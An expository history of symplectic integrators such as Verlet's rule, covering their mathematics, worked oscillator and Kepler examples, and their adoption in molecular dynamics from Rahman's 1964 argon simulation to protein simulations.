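# How symplectic integration was adopted in molecular dynamics and solar-system simulation

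## Step-by-step simulation of motion and how its errors accumulate

A symplectic integrator computes the motion of a mechanical system in small time steps, each of which preserves a geometric property of the exact motion. Chemists and physicists use these integrators in molecular dynamics, which simulates matter as moving atoms, and astronomers use them to follow planets over millions or billions of years. Chin and Scuro, in *Exact evolution of symplectic integrators and their phase errors*, call them the methods of choice in both fields. Their main attraction is that the computed total energy stays near its starting value over a very long run, whereas with many other methods it drifts without limit. The usual account is that researchers adopted them because simulated liquids heated up and simulated planets strayed under earlier methods, but researchers also chose them for their speed, simplicity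 and low memory use. This history is still useful because an optimizer, a program that searches for the inputs, designs or behaviour that score highest in a simulator, may get its best scores from errors in the simulated motion.

### Newton's equations in steps

Newton's second law gives the acceleration of every body once the positions of all the bodies are known: x'' = f(x), where x stands for all the positions and f for the forces divided by the masses. Most systems of three or more bodies have no usable formula for their motion, so a computer advances them a little at a time. The integrator is the rule that computes the next positions and velocities from the present ones, and the time step, h, is the amount of simulated time each update covers. Computing all the forces once is called a force evaluation, and with many bodies it is usually the slowest part of a step.

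The simplest integrator is the explicit Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ,  vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + h f(xₙ)

One step of Euler's method, of length h, makes an error proportional to h². Reaching a given time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h, so the accumulated error is proportional to h, and the method is called first-order. For a method of order p, the accumulated error at a fixed time shrinks in proportion to hᵖ. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) achieves its higher order by evaluating the forces four times in each step, once at the start, twice at trial points halfway and once at a trial end point, and taking a weighted average of the results.

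Liu and Brio (2024), in *Energy-superconvergent Runge-Kutta Time Discretizations*, measured how a method's order affects its error on a simple oscillator followed to time 80. When they halved the step from 0.2 to 0.1, the largest position error fell about sixteenfold for RK4, from 0.00103 to 0.000065, and fourfold for the Verlet method, a second-order rule described below, from 0.134 to 0.033. Order thus describes how the error falls as the step shrinks over a fixed stretch of time. It is a poor guide for simulating a protein or a solar system, where limited computing time forces a large step and the simulated time keeps growing.

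### What exact motion preserves

To describe a system fully at one moment, we need both the positions and the momenta (mass times velocity) of its bodies. Each point in phase space specifies all of these positions and momenta. For one body moving along a line, phase space is a plane with position on one axis and momentum on the other. As the body moves, its state traces a curve in that plane.

The Hamiltonian is the function that gives the total energy in terms of positions q and momenta p. For ordinary mechanical systems it is kinetic plus potential energy, and the motion follows from its slopes:

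H(p, q) = p²/2m + U(q),  q' = ∂H/∂p,  p' = −∂H/∂q

For a body of mass 1, these equations reduce to x' = v and v' = −dU/dx, which is Newton's law with f = −dU/dx. H is constant along any exact solution. A lasting rise or fall of total energy in a simulation that should conserve it is called energy drift. A rise is also called heating, because the kinetic energy of the atoms sets the temperature.

Exact motion of this kind is also reversible. If a planet's velocity were reversed, the planet would retrace its path. An integrator with step Φ is time-reversible if, whenever Φ takes (x, v) to (X, V), it also takes (X, −V) to (x, −v).

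The property called symplecticity is harder to picture. Take a small patch of starting points in the phase plane of one body and let every point in it move. The patch may stretch into a thin sliver, but its area never changes. With several bodies or dimensions there is one such plane for each coordinate and its momentum. Exact motion then preserves the sum of the areas of the patch's shadows on all these planes, counted with a sign for orientation. If M is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, the condition is

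MᵀJM = J,  where J has the block rows (0, I) and (−I, 0)

For one body moving on a line, the symplectic condition reduces to det M = 1, where M is the Jacobian matrix of the map from the old position and momentum to the new ones. A symplectic integrator satisfies the condition exactly at every step, whatever the step size. Numerical analysts began to study this property seriously only in the 1980s.

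Neither reversibility nor symplecticity implies the other. Modifying Euler's method to update the position with the new velocity gives a method that is symplectic but not time-reversible. Chin and Scuro showed that, for an oscillator whose exact path in the phase plane is an ellipse, the points computed by this method lie on a tilted ellipse. Time-reversible symplectic methods do not produce this tilt.

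### The Verlet method in three forms

The method that molecular dynamics took from Loup Verlet's 1967 paper, and that astronomers had used long before him, comes from adding two Taylor expansions. Expand x(t + h) and x(t − h) about the time t and add them. The terms with odd powers of h cancel, and what remains up to the third power is x(t + h) + x(t − h) = 2x(t) + h²x''(t). Putting f in place of x'' gives the two-step form, which contains no velocities:

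xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + h² f(xₙ)

The leapfrog form keeps velocities at times halfway between the positions, so that each quantity jumps over the other:

vₙ₊½ = vₙ₋½ + h f(xₙ),  xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ₊½

Velocity Verlet, the third form, has both quantities at the same moments:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ + ½h² f(xₙ),  vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + ½h [f(xₙ) + f(xₙ₊₁)]

The two-step, leapfrog and velocity Verlet forms all generate the same positions. In the leapfrog form, xₙ₊₁ − xₙ = h vₙ₊½ and xₙ − xₙ₋₁ = h vₙ₋½. Subtracting the second equation from the first and applying the leapfrog velocity rule gives the two-step form. Velocity Verlet becomes leapfrog if we define vₙ₊½ as vₙ + ½h f(xₙ). The position rule is then xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ₊½, and successive half-step velocities differ by exactly h f(xₙ).

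The three forms need matching starting values. For the force f(x) = −x with h = 0.5, starting at x = 1 with zero velocity, velocity Verlet gives x₁ = 0.875 directly. The two-step form needs that value as an input, and leapfrog needs v½ = −0.25. All three then give x₂ = 0.53125, compared with the exact value cos 1 ≈ 0.5403.

In practice the forms differ in which velocities they provide and in round-off error, which comes from storing numbers with a limited number of digits. The two-step form loses digits because it adds a tiny quantity, h² f, to much larger ones. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, recommend leapfrog as the version that needs the least computation and is numerically more stable. Every form needs only one new force evaluation per step.

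A velocity Verlet step can be split into three moves. A half kick changes the velocity by ½h f(x) while the position stays fixed, a drift changes the position by hv while the velocity stays fixed, and a second half kick completes the step. Each move is a shear of the phase plane, like pushing a deck of cards sideways. Shears preserve area, so the whole step does too, which makes it symplectic. The step is also time-reversible, because the sequence of moves is the same forwards and backwards.

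### One oscillator, three integrators

The equation x'' = −x describes a weight on a spring, in units that make the period 2π. Its energy is ½(v² + x²), and its exact path in the phase plane is a circle. The force is simple enough that the long-run behaviour of an integrator follows from algebra.

For explicit Euler, squaring and adding the two update formulas gives vₙ₊₁² + xₙ₊₁² = (1 + h²)(vₙ² + xₙ²). The energy therefore grows by the same factor, 1 + h², at every step, which is a 25% increase when h = 0.5. A much smaller step only slows the growth. At h = 0.01, the energy still grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 10,000 steps, or about 16 periods.

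RK4 loses energy instead. An exact step rotates the phase plane by the angle h, which amounts to multiplication by the complex number e^(ih), and RK4 replaces that exponential with its Taylor series up to the fourth power, as the University of Arizona course notes *ODE Integrators II* explain. The squared length of the truncated series is the factor by which the energy changes in one step:

1 − h⁶/72 + h⁸/576

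At h = 0.5, the energy loss is 0.021% per step, too little to notice on a short plot. After 10,000 steps, or about 800 periods, 12% of the energy remains. A University of Illinois teaching notebook, *Dissipation in Runge-Kutta Methods*, runs the same oscillator with the same step to time 800, when this formula gives 71% of the energy remaining. The same factors, 1 + h² for Euler and the expression above for RK4, are the determinants of the two methods' step matrices, so Euler expands areas in the phase plane and RK4 shrinks them.

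For velocity Verlet the new state is xₙ₊₁ = (1 − h²/2)xₙ + h vₙ and vₙ₊₁ = (1 − h²/2)vₙ − h(1 − h²/4)xₙ. Multiplying out shows that the combination

v² + (1 − h²/4)x²

has exactly the same value after the step as before it. The computed points therefore stay on one fixed ellipse. With h = 0.5 and a start at x = 1, v = 0, the conserved quantity is 0.9375. Twice the true energy exceeds it by 0.0625x², so the true energy swings between 93.75% and 100% of its first value, and it will do the same after a billion steps as after ten, apart from round-off. The guarantee lapses at h = 2, where the coefficient of x² vanishes and the ellipse ceases to close. For an oscillator of frequency ω the limit is hω < 2.

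At a step of h = 0.5, RK4 reproduces the timing of the swing more accurately than Verlet. Chin and Scuro derive the frequency of Verlet's computed motion as arccos(1 − h²/2)/h, which is 1.0107 at this step, so the simulated weight swings 1.1% too fast. It is half a cycle ahead after about 47 periods and a full cycle ahead after 93. RK4's frequency, calculated from the angle of the truncated series, is only 0.05% too low, so its simulated weight takes about 2,100 periods to fall a full cycle behind. By then it has less than half a percent of its original energy.

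| Method, at h = 0.5 | Energy after 10,000 steps | Frequency error | Force evaluations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | about 10⁹⁶⁹ times the start | −7.3% | 1 |
| RK4 | 12% of the start | −0.05% | 4 |
| Velocity Verlet | between 94% and 100% of the start | +1.1% | 1 |

On short runs, RK4 can be more accurate than Verlet in both position and energy. In Liu and Brio's test at h = 0.4, which lasts about 13 periods, the largest position error was 0.53 for Verlet and 0.016 for RK4. At the end, Verlet's energy was 3.3% low and RK4's was 1.1% low. Equal steps favour RK4, though, because it evaluates the force four times per step. With a step of 0.1, Verlet uses the same number of force evaluations as RK4. Its position error then drops to 0.033, still twice that of RK4, but its energy error at the end drops to 0.25%. Which method is better therefore depends on the length of the run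 and what the user needs from it.

A method can keep its energy error bounded, or even at zero, and still compute the wrong trajectory. The implicit midpoint rule, a symplectic method that has to solve an equation at every step, conserves the oscillator's energy exactly for any h, but at h = 0.5 the simulated frequency is 2% too low.

The oscillator also hides one effect of RK4's energy loss. Its period is the same for large and small swings, so losing energy does not affect the timing, whereas a planet that loses energy falls into a smaller orbit with a shorter period. Good results on the oscillator do not guarantee good results on harder problems either. Portillo and Sanz-Serna (1995), in *Lack of Dissipativity Is Not Symplecticness*, built a fourth-order method that neither gains nor loses amplitude on the oscillator at small steps, and found that such methods do not in general share the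 advantages of symplectic ones.

### The energy that a symplectic method does conserve

The ellipse on which Verlet's points lie is an instance of something general. When a symplectic integrator runs with a small fixed step, its computed points follow, almost exactly, the true motion of a slightly different mechanical system. The energy function of that system is the modified Hamiltonian. For Verlet it is the true Hamiltonian plus corrections in h², h⁴ and so on; for one particle of mass 1 the first correction is h²(v²U''/12 − U'²/24), where U' and U'' are the first and second derivatives of the potential energy. Since the modified Hamiltonian hardly changes and the true energy differs from it by an amount proportional to h², the true energy can wobble but has nowhere to drift. The conditions follow from the construction. The forces must derive from an energy, or there is no Hamiltonian to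 modify. They must be smooth, because each further correction brings in higher derivatives of U. The step must stay fixed, because the modified Hamiltonian depends on h, and a run that keeps changing its step keeps changing the quantity it conserves. And the step must be short compared with the fastest vibration in the system. The series of corrections generally diverges, so the argument has to cut it off at the best place. For analytic Hamiltonians (those that equal their own Taylor series near each point) Hairer and colleagues bound the energy error at time t by

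C h² + C₀ t e^(−c/h)

for times up to e^(c/h), where C, C₀ and c do not depend on h or t, and c is inversely proportional to the highest frequency.

Molecular simulations often fail to meet that last condition. Hairer and colleagues note that they routinely use steps with hω near ½ for the fastest vibration, where the exponential term is no longer small and the proof guarantees nothing. The same is true of the oscillator at h = 0.5, whose good behaviour follows from its own exact algebra. For chains that mix stiff springs of a single high frequency with soft ones, Hairer and colleagues report a weaker theorem. Below the limit hω = 2, and away from certain resonant step sizes, the time-averaged energy stays constant over long times up to an error proportional to h. The theory therefore does not fully justify practice in molecular dynamics. Toxvaerd, Heilmann and Dyre (2012), in *Energy conservation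 in molecular dynamics simulations of classical systems*, nevertheless use a modified Hamiltonian, which they call a "shadow Hamiltonian", to explain why the energy in Verlet simulations fluctuates around a steady mean.

The modified Hamiltonian need not be the only function that fits the computed points. *Non-unique Hamiltonians for Discrete Symplectic Dynamics* (2024) proves that infinitely many functions fit them for the oscillator, however small the step. One family arises because points recorded only once per step look the same whether the system turned through a small angle in between or through that angle plus a whole revolution. The bound on the energy still holds because it requires only one such function close to the true energy.

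### A planet on an elongated orbit

Hairer and colleagues use the Kepler problem, a single planet attracted by a fixed sun, to illustrate how methods differ. Their orbit has an eccentricity of 0.6 (a circle has 0), so the planet's distance from the sun varies between 0.4 and 1.6 in units of half the ellipse's long axis. The planet moves four times as fast at its nearest point as at its farthest. The period is 2π. They compare Verlet with Runge's method, which takes a trial half step and uses the velocity and force found there for the full step. Both methods are second-order, and from the same start they compute the same first position.

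They ran both methods at h = 0.1 and h = 0.05, first for just under one revolution and then for 300 steps at the larger value and 1,200 at the smaller, or roughly five and ten revolutions. The methods behaved very similarly for the first steps. Over the longer runs, Runge's solution deteriorated badly, while Verlet's stayed close to an ellipse of the right size and shape whose long axis slowly turned. This rotation is an error of Verlet's method, because the true ellipse does not turn. An astronomer who didn't know this might attribute the rotation to the pull of another planet.

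*Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the opening chapter of the same authors' textbook, extends the test to 4,000 steps at h = 0.05, about 32 revolutions. Verlet again produced a slowly turning ellipse, while explicit Euler spiralled outwards over the same length of time, even with a step a hundred times smaller. The chapter also reports that with Verlet the angular momentum is exact apart from round-off, the energy error stays proportional to h² however long the run, and the position error grows in proportion to time. With explicit Euler, the energy error grows in proportion to time and the position error in proportion to time squared. The position error grows faster because the orbital period depends on the energy. As the energy error grows, the period moves further from its true value, and the resulting timing errors add up with each orbit.

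The slower growth of position error occurs only in regular motion. The chapter repeats the comparison on the Hénon–Heiles model, a simplified description of a star moving through a galaxy, which is nearly regular at low energy and chaotic at higher energy. In the chaotic case the position error grew exponentially for every method, including Verlet, though explicit Euler was still the worst. Position errors behave in much the same way in a simulated liquid, but the aim there is to compute averages such as temperature and pressure, not the path of any one atom. Hairer and colleagues wrote in 2003 that countless computations since Verlet's had confirmed that his method gets such averages right, but that they knew of no rigorous proof of this.

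## Liquid argon, 1964 to 1967: Rahman's method and Verlet's

The first simulations of moving molecules needed no time step. Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at the Livermore laboratory in California, published their first results for hard spheres in 1957. Hard spheres travel in straight lines until they collide, so a program can jump from one collision to the next. Real atoms constantly push and pull on each other, and Alder and Wainwright warned that realistic forces would slow the calculation considerably. Seven years passed before Aneesur Rahman, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, simulated a liquid with such forces. Battimelli, Ciccotti and Greco write in *Computer Meets Theoretical Physics* (2020) that he was studying how liquids scatter neutrons and wanted a model to check his theory. They think he had probably not even read Alder and Wainwright's papers.

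### Rahman's 864 atoms

Rahman's 1964 paper, *Correlations in the Motion of Atoms in Liquid Argon*, follows 864 atoms in a cubic box about 35 ångströms wide, at a temperature of 94.4 K and a density of 1.374 grams per cubic centimetre. An atom that leaves through one face of the box re-enters through the opposite face. Each pair of atoms a distance r apart has the Lennard-Jones potential energy

V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

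with σ = 3.4 ångströms and ε equal to Boltzmann's constant k times 120 K. The first term makes the atoms repel at short range and the second makes them attract further out. Rahman ignored pairs more than 2.25σ apart.

His integrator was a predictor–corrector method, which extrapolates the motion, evaluates the forces at the extrapolated positions and uses them to correct the extrapolation. With a for acceleration, each step began with a prediction from the previous position and the present velocity:

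x̄ₙ₊₁ = xₙ₋₁ + 2h vₙ

The program computed the forces at the predicted positions, which gave a trial value of aₙ₊₁, and then corrected the velocities and positions:

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + ½h(aₙ + aₙ₊₁),  xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + ½h(vₙ + vₙ₊₁)

The forces were computed at the predicted positions, so they are slightly wrong for the corrected ones. Rahman could make a second pass, recomputing the forces at the corrected positions and repeating the correction. He compared one pass with two, found that the second improved the precision slightly, and used two for his published results.

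The time step was 10⁻¹⁴ seconds and the run lasted 780 steps, or 7.8 picoseconds. One predictor–corrector cycle took about 45 seconds on a CDC 3600 mainframe, even though Rahman had written the slowest parts of the program in machine language. The whole run therefore took just under ten hours if a cycle covers a full step, or nearly twenty if each corrector pass counts as a cycle.

A run this short was enough because Rahman wanted to know how an atom's motion at one moment is related to its motion a little later, and most of that relation is gone within a few picoseconds. The arrangement of the atoms agreed well with X-ray measurements, but their diffusion rate was 15% below the experimental value. Rahman looked for the error in the force law rather than the integrator, and suggested that a softer repulsion between the atoms might reduce the gap.

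The sign in his results that energy was conserved is that the temperature held steady throughout the run. This is a weak test, because the temperature of so few atoms fluctuates by a percent or two from moment to moment even when the total energy is exactly constant. A steady average therefore rules out only a fairly large drift.

### Verlet's rule and his neighbour list

Loup Verlet, a theorist at Orsay, near Paris, had worked on approximate equations for the structure of liquids. In 1965 he went to New York for a year at the invitation of the physicist Joel Lebowitz. According to Battimelli and colleagues, Rahman's paper intrigued him, and he saw that the method could yield properties nobody had yet calculated with it, such as the specific heat. His own paper, *Computer "Experiments" on Classical Fluids*, reached the *Physical Review* in January 1967. It again used 864 Lennard-Jones atoms,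 now at many temperatures and densities, and the calculated equilibrium properties agreed very well with those of argon.

Verlet's integrator was the two-step rule that now has his name. Its relation to Rahman's is easiest to see when both position updates are in terms of the velocity at the start of the step:

Rahman: xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ + ¼h²(aₙ + aₙ₊₁)

Verlet: xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ + ½h² aₙ

Rahman's formula contains the new acceleration, which depends on the new positions, so he needed a prediction and repeated passes. Verlet's formula contains only the acceleration already known, so each step takes one force evaluation, whereas Rahman's two passes needed at least two.

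Verlet's rule also needs less memory. From one step to the next it keeps two positions for each atom, or 5,184 numbers for 864 atoms in three dimensions. Rahman's scheme keeps two positions, a velocity and an acceleration, or 10,368 numbers. But Verlet had to calculate each velocity from the positions one step before and after, as (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ₋₁)/2h, so the kinetic energy at any step is available only one step later.

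The same paper also introduced the neighbour list, which is unrelated to the integrator. With 864 atoms there are 372,816 pairs, and a simple program checks the distance between every pair each time it computes the forces. At Rahman's density and cut-off, an atom has only about 38 others within range, so roughly one pair in 22 contributes to the forces. Verlet's program stored a list of nearby pairs and checked only those for several steps. The list has to extend somewhat beyond the cut-off, and the program must rebuild it before any unlisted pair can come within range.

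Battimelli and colleagues say the list saved a factor of 4 to 20, cutting calculations of up to an hour to a few minutes. The upper figure is close to 22, the most that the number of pairs allows. The new integrator saved a factor of two over Rahman's two passes, or three if his program also recomputed the forces after the last correction. Most of the speed therefore came from the list, which would have worked just as well with Rahman's integrator. Verlet also had a powerful new Control Data machine at New York University, so the two projects' running times are not a fair comparison of their methods.

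The list also makes it doubtful that Verlet chose the new rule mainly to save memory, since he was evidently willing to use more memory to gain speed. A list extending to 3σ, for example, holds about 39,000 pairs, several times as many entries as the rule saved.

### Whether drift would have shown

We can roughly estimate how much energy Rahman's method gained or lost by applying it to an oscillator of frequency ω. Repeating his corrector until the result stops changing gives the trapezoidal rule, which, like the implicit midpoint rule, conserves the oscillator's energy exactly. Stopping early leaves a small energy error with the same sign at every step. For a small time step h, one pass loses about (hω)⁴/2 of the energy per step, and two passes gain about (hω)⁶/8. These rates assume that each step starts with the forces from the last pass of the previous step. Recomputing those forces halves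 both rates but requires one more force evaluation per step.

Rahman found that the atoms' velocities varied mostly at frequencies around 3 × 10¹² radians per second, which makes hω about 0.03. At that value, two passes gain less than one part in ten million over the whole run. The table is for a vibration about three times as fast, with hω = 0.1.

| Method | Force evaluations per step | Energy over 780 steps |
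|---|---|---|
| Rahman's, one pass | 1 | falls by about 4% |
| Rahman's, two passes | 2 | rises by about 0.01% |
| Verlet's | 1 | fluctuates by up to 0.25%, with no drift |

On this estimate, Rahman's method conserved energy better over his 780 steps than Verlet's would have with the same time step. Its slow energy gain would have matched the size of Verlet's fluctuation only after about 20,000 steps, roughly 25 times the length of Rahman's run. The estimate treats the liquid as a collection of oscillators, but the force between two atoms rises steeply when they come close, so the true figures may be much larger. Even so, an energy error of 0.01% would have to be many times larger before a user noticed it.

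The one-pass result makes it hard to separate speed neatly from drift. Rahman's scheme could match Verlet's one force evaluation per step, but it then lost energy steadily. Verlet's rule needed only one evaluation and did not drift, so someone who chose it purely for speed would also have got the better energy behaviour.

Toxvaerd (2024), in *Newton's algorithm for discrete classical dynamics*, goes further and argues that Verlet's rule conserves energy exactly. He accepts that the energy fluctuates when calculated in the usual way, from Verlet's expression for the velocity, but attributes the fluctuation to that calculation. He instead takes the kinetic energy from the straight-line motion between force evaluations and defines the change in potential energy as minus the work done by the forces. The sum is then constant at every step. His algebra is correct, but it does not require the forces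 to derive from a potential. The sum would also stay constant under forces that steadily add energy to the atoms, so its constancy is not evidence against drift. The evidence for Verlet's rule is still that the energy calculated in the usual way has a steady long-run average.

### Why Verlet chose the rule

Forty years later Verlet described his choice in a memoir, *Chimères et Paradoxes* (2007), which Battimelli and colleagues quote. He listed the integrator among several "procedures to speed up the calculations", giving no other purpose for it, and called it "Simple, stable, and accurate". He did not contrast it with Rahman's method. "Stable" might refer to the energy, but it might equally mean that the computed motion does not blow up.

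The 1967 paper introduced the rule "without any explanation", as Toxvaerd (2023) notes in *Discrete Molecular Dynamics*. Toxvaerd first heard of the method in 1966, when Lebowitz presented Verlet's preliminary results at a conference in Copenhagen. His account of its origin is second-hand. His supervisor, Eigil Præstgaard, who had been at Yeshiva University in New York at the same time as Verlet, told him that the method came from adding two Taylor expansions, a derivation that does not involve energy.

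None of these accounts attributes the change even partly to energy drift in Rahman's simulation. The history by Battimelli and colleagues, which draws on the recollections of Verlet's Orsay colleagues, presents Rahman's calculation as a success that Verlet wanted to extend. For this first step in the adoption of symplectic integrators, nothing that Verlet and the people around him recorded supports the usual story that spurious heating drove the field to change.

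Verlet did have a reason to care about energy. With Lebowitz and Jerome Percus he showed in 1967 how to obtain the specific heat from fluctuations in a simulation at constant total energy. If c is the heat capacity per atom, the variance of the kinetic energy of N atoms is

(3/2)N k²T²(1 − 3k/2c)

A drift in the total energy would add to these fluctuations and distort the result. But for 864 atoms, the formula allows the kinetic energy to fluctuate by up to 2.8%, so the drift would have to approach 1% to have much effect. Verlet may have watched for drift because he needed constant energy, but that does not show that he saw any in Rahman's method.

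Verlet could hardly have chosen the rule because it is symplectic. René De Vogelaere had proved that it is in 1956, but according to Hairer and colleagues, he submitted the paper to a journal and it never appeared. They know of no one who followed it up before Ronald Ruth in 1983 and Feng Kang in 1985. Researchers had used the method in molecular dynamics for more than fifteen years before anyone explained why it works so well over long runs.

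### Newton, Delambre and Störmer

The rule was much older than Verlet's paper. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) uses it in Proposition I, to prove that a planet's line to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton divides time into equal parts. In the first part the body moves in a straight line from A to B, and with no force it would go on an equal distance to a point c. At B, however, it receives a sudden impulse towards the centre of force, which carries it to C instead. The displacement from c to C is h² times the acceleration at B, so

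C − B = (B − A) + h² f(B)

This is the two-step rule, with A, B and C as three successive positions. The triangles that the body sweeps out in successive intervals have equal areas, because the impulse moves the third corner parallel to the line from B to the centre. The construction therefore preserves angular momentum at any step size.

Toxvaerd calls this Newton's algorithm and thinks the method should be named after Newton. In Proposition I, though, Newton is proving a theorem, and he ends by letting the number of triangles grow without limit. Work from before the *Principia* gives a better reason to call it a method of calculation. Toxvaerd, following the historian Michael Nauenberg, reports that between 1679 and 1684 Newton and Robert Hooke used the same geometrical construction to obtain orbits.

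The French astronomer Jean-Baptiste Delambre used the rule in 1792 to calculate logarithms and astronomical tables. In a table with evenly spaced entries, it calculates each new entry from the two before it and an estimate of the second derivative. Around 1860 Johann Encke applied it to the disturbances of planetary orbits. In 1907 Carl Störmer, whose name is often paired with Verlet's, computed the paths of charged particles in the earth's magnetic field to explain the aurora. Hairer and colleagues, who give these examples, note that Störmer used higher-order variants, so the plain rule is the simplest member of his family of methods.

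Verlet found some of these forerunners himself after he became interested in the history of science. *Molecular dynamics and time reversibility* (Levesque and Verlet, 1993) already cites both Delambre and Störmer. He seems to have learned of the passage in Newton's *Principia* later, only shortly before his death in 2019, according to Toxvaerd. That is odd, since Hairer and colleagues had discussed the passage in print in 2003, in the same paragraph as Verlet's own discoveries, and the physicist Richard Feynman had explained Newton's diagram in a public lecture in 1964. But Hairer and colleagues do not say that Verlet noticed the passage, so the two accounts can both be true.

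### From Orsay to other groups

When Verlet returned to Orsay in 1966, he had to rewrite the program he had brought from the New York machine to run on the science faculty's UNIVAC computer. The group that formed around him included Dominique Levesque, Jean-Pierre Hansen, Daniel Schiff and Jean-Jacques Weis. They soon moved on from argon to liquid metals, rigid two-atom molecules and plasmas. In *The origin of computational statistical mechanics in France*, Levesque and Hansen (2018) describe Orsay as the place where such computer experiments first flourished in Europe before spreading across the continent.

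The spread of simulation is easier to trace than the spread of Verlet's integrator. Konrad Singer and Ian McDonald, near London, thanked Verlet in December 1967 for a preprint of his paper, and Weis went to California to work with Alder. Such contacts spread programs and ideas, but much of the Orsay group's work used the Monte Carlo method, which samples arrangements of atoms at random and needs no integrator. Stronger evidence of the integrator's spread comes from 1982, when William Swope, Hans Andersen and two colleagues published the velocity form of Verlet's rule in a study of small water clusters. Predictor–corrector methods remained in use through these years, and direct comparisons with Verlet's rule came when simulations turned to larger molecules.

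## Proteins and polymers, 1976 to 1997: predictor–corrector methods against Verlet

Rahman's time step for argon, 10 femtoseconds (1 fs is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), is about as long as one vibration of a chemical bond. Argon atoms form no bonds, but a protein has hundreds or thousands of them, and simulating their vibrations requires a step of about half a femtosecond. Wilfred van Gunsteren and Herman Berendsen, chemists at Groningen in the Netherlands, compared integrators for such molecules for more than a decade. Their *Computer Simulation of Molecular Dynamics* (1990) lists a 20-picosecond protein run from 1977. At half a femtosecond per step, that is 40,000 steps, about fifty times as many as Rahman took. Anyone planning such a run wanted the integrator that allowed the longest step. In the 1970s the strongest rival to Verlet's rule was a predictor–corrector method by the numerical analyst C.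 William Gear.

### Gear's method and Beeman's

Gear's method stores several time derivatives of each atom's position. The University of Illinois notes *Gear predictor-corrector algorithm* scale them by powers of the time step: r₀ = x, r₁ = hx', r₂ = h²x''/2 and r₃ = h³x'''/6. A step of the four-value version starts by extrapolating all of them with Taylor series:

r₀ → r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃
r₁ → r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃
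r₂ → r₂ + 3r₃
r₃ → r₃

The program then computes the force at the predicted position. The difference between h²f/2 and the predicted r₂ measures the extrapolation error. The program multiplies this difference by 1/6, 5/6, 1 and 1/3 and adds the results to the four values in order. Versions with five or six values carry more derivatives and use other multipliers. A program could repeat the correction with a new force, as Rahman's did, but the Helsinki lecture notes *Introduction to molecular dynamics* (2015) advise against it because computing forces takes so much time. With a single correction, Gear's method needs one force evaluation per step, the same as Verlet's.

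Its appeal was that it got more accuracy from that one evaluation. If we eliminate everything except the predicted positions, the four-value version becomes

xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁ = (h²/12)(14fₙ − 5fₙ₋₁ + 4fₙ₋₂ − fₙ₋₃)

This is one of Störmer's higher-order rules. Verlet's rule has only h²fₙ on the right. The three older forces raise the accuracy from second to fourth order, but they make the method one-sided in time and therefore not time-reversible.

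For the oscillator from the first section and a small step, the four-value version loses about (hω)⁶/12 of the energy per step, the five-value version gains about 3(hω)⁶/40, and the six-value version gains about 0.15(hω)⁸. The table gives the result after 10,000 steps.

| hω | Gear, four values | Gear, five values | Gear, six values | Verlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | loses 0.08% | gains 0.07% | gains 0.001% | fluctuates by 0.25% |
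| 0.2 | loses 5% | gains 5% | gains 0.4% | fluctuates by 1% |
| 0.4 | loses 96% | grows more than tenfold | more than doubles | fluctuates by 4% |

Every version of Gear's method beats Verlet's at the smallest step, even over 10,000 steps, but none is usable for a run of that length at the largest step. For a bond that vibrates once every 10 fs, the three rows correspond to steps of about 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 fs. At 0.5 fs, the six-value version would double the energy of such a vibration in about 27 ps if nothing removed the energy. That is longer than the 1977 protein run, so a user at the time could reasonably have preferred Gear's method.

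David Beeman's method, from 1976, looks like a compromise between Gear's method and Verlet's. It uses one older acceleration a = f(x) to improve both updates:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ + (h²/6)(4aₙ − aₙ₋₁)
vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + (h/6)(2aₙ₊₁ + 5aₙ − aₙ₋₁)

Beeman's method computes exactly the same positions as Verlet's. Subtracting the position formula for one step from the formula for the next, and using the velocity formula to replace the difference of velocities, cancels the older accelerations and leaves xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁ = h²aₙ. Beeman's velocities are more accurate than Verlet's, so the total energy calculated from them fluctuates less. On the oscillator, the fluctuation is about a third as large as with Verlet's velocities.

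A comparison based on energy error could therefore rank Beeman's method above Verlet's, even though the atoms follow the same path in both. Van Gunsteren and Berendsen point out that the trajectories are identical and choose leapfrog because it needs less memory and arithmetic. The Force Field X simulation software still includes a variant of Beeman's method, which Schnieders documents in *Class BetterBeeman*.

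### From Gear to leapfrog

In their first comparison, published in 1977, van Gunsteren and Berendsen found that Gear's method worked best for molecules whose bonds were free to vibrate. When they held the bond lengths fixed, Gear's method and Verlet's performed about equally well.

Fixing the bond lengths allowed a longer time step. The usual procedure, called SHAKE, first moves all the atoms as if they had no bonds. It then takes each bonded pair in turn and shifts the two atoms along the direction their bond had before the move, until they are the right distance apart. Correcting one bond disturbs its neighbours, so the program repeats the corrections until every length is within a set tolerance. According to van Gunsteren and Berendsen, a suitable step for a large molecule is 0.5 fs with free bonds, 1 fs with only the bonds to hydrogen fixed, and 2 fs with all bonds fixed. SHAKE adds about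 10% to the computing time.

Their 1990 review also suggests why Gear's method lost its advantage when the bonds were fixed. Extrapolating from higher derivatives helps only if those derivatives predict the next force. A bond vibrates almost like a spring, so its force is easy to predict. The remaining forces in a protein or a polar liquid are noisier, partly because programs ignore electrical forces beyond a cut-off distance, which makes the force on an atom jump whenever a neighbour crosses that distance. The length of the step relative to the fastest motion seems a less likely explanation, because it was the same in both cases. The review gives periods of about 10 fs for bond stretching and 40 fs for the next fastest group of motions, so a step of 0.5 fs with free bonds and one of 2 fs with fixed bonds are each a twentieth of the fastest period.

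Further evidence for Verlet's method came in 1986, when Berendsen and van Gunsteren measured how the energy error in a protein simulation depended on the time step, for Verlet's method and for Gear methods of increasing order. According to the course notes *Verlet Integration*, Verlet's method was considerably more stable at large steps. Raising the order of Gear's method made it only slightly more efficient, and beyond the seventh order it got worse.

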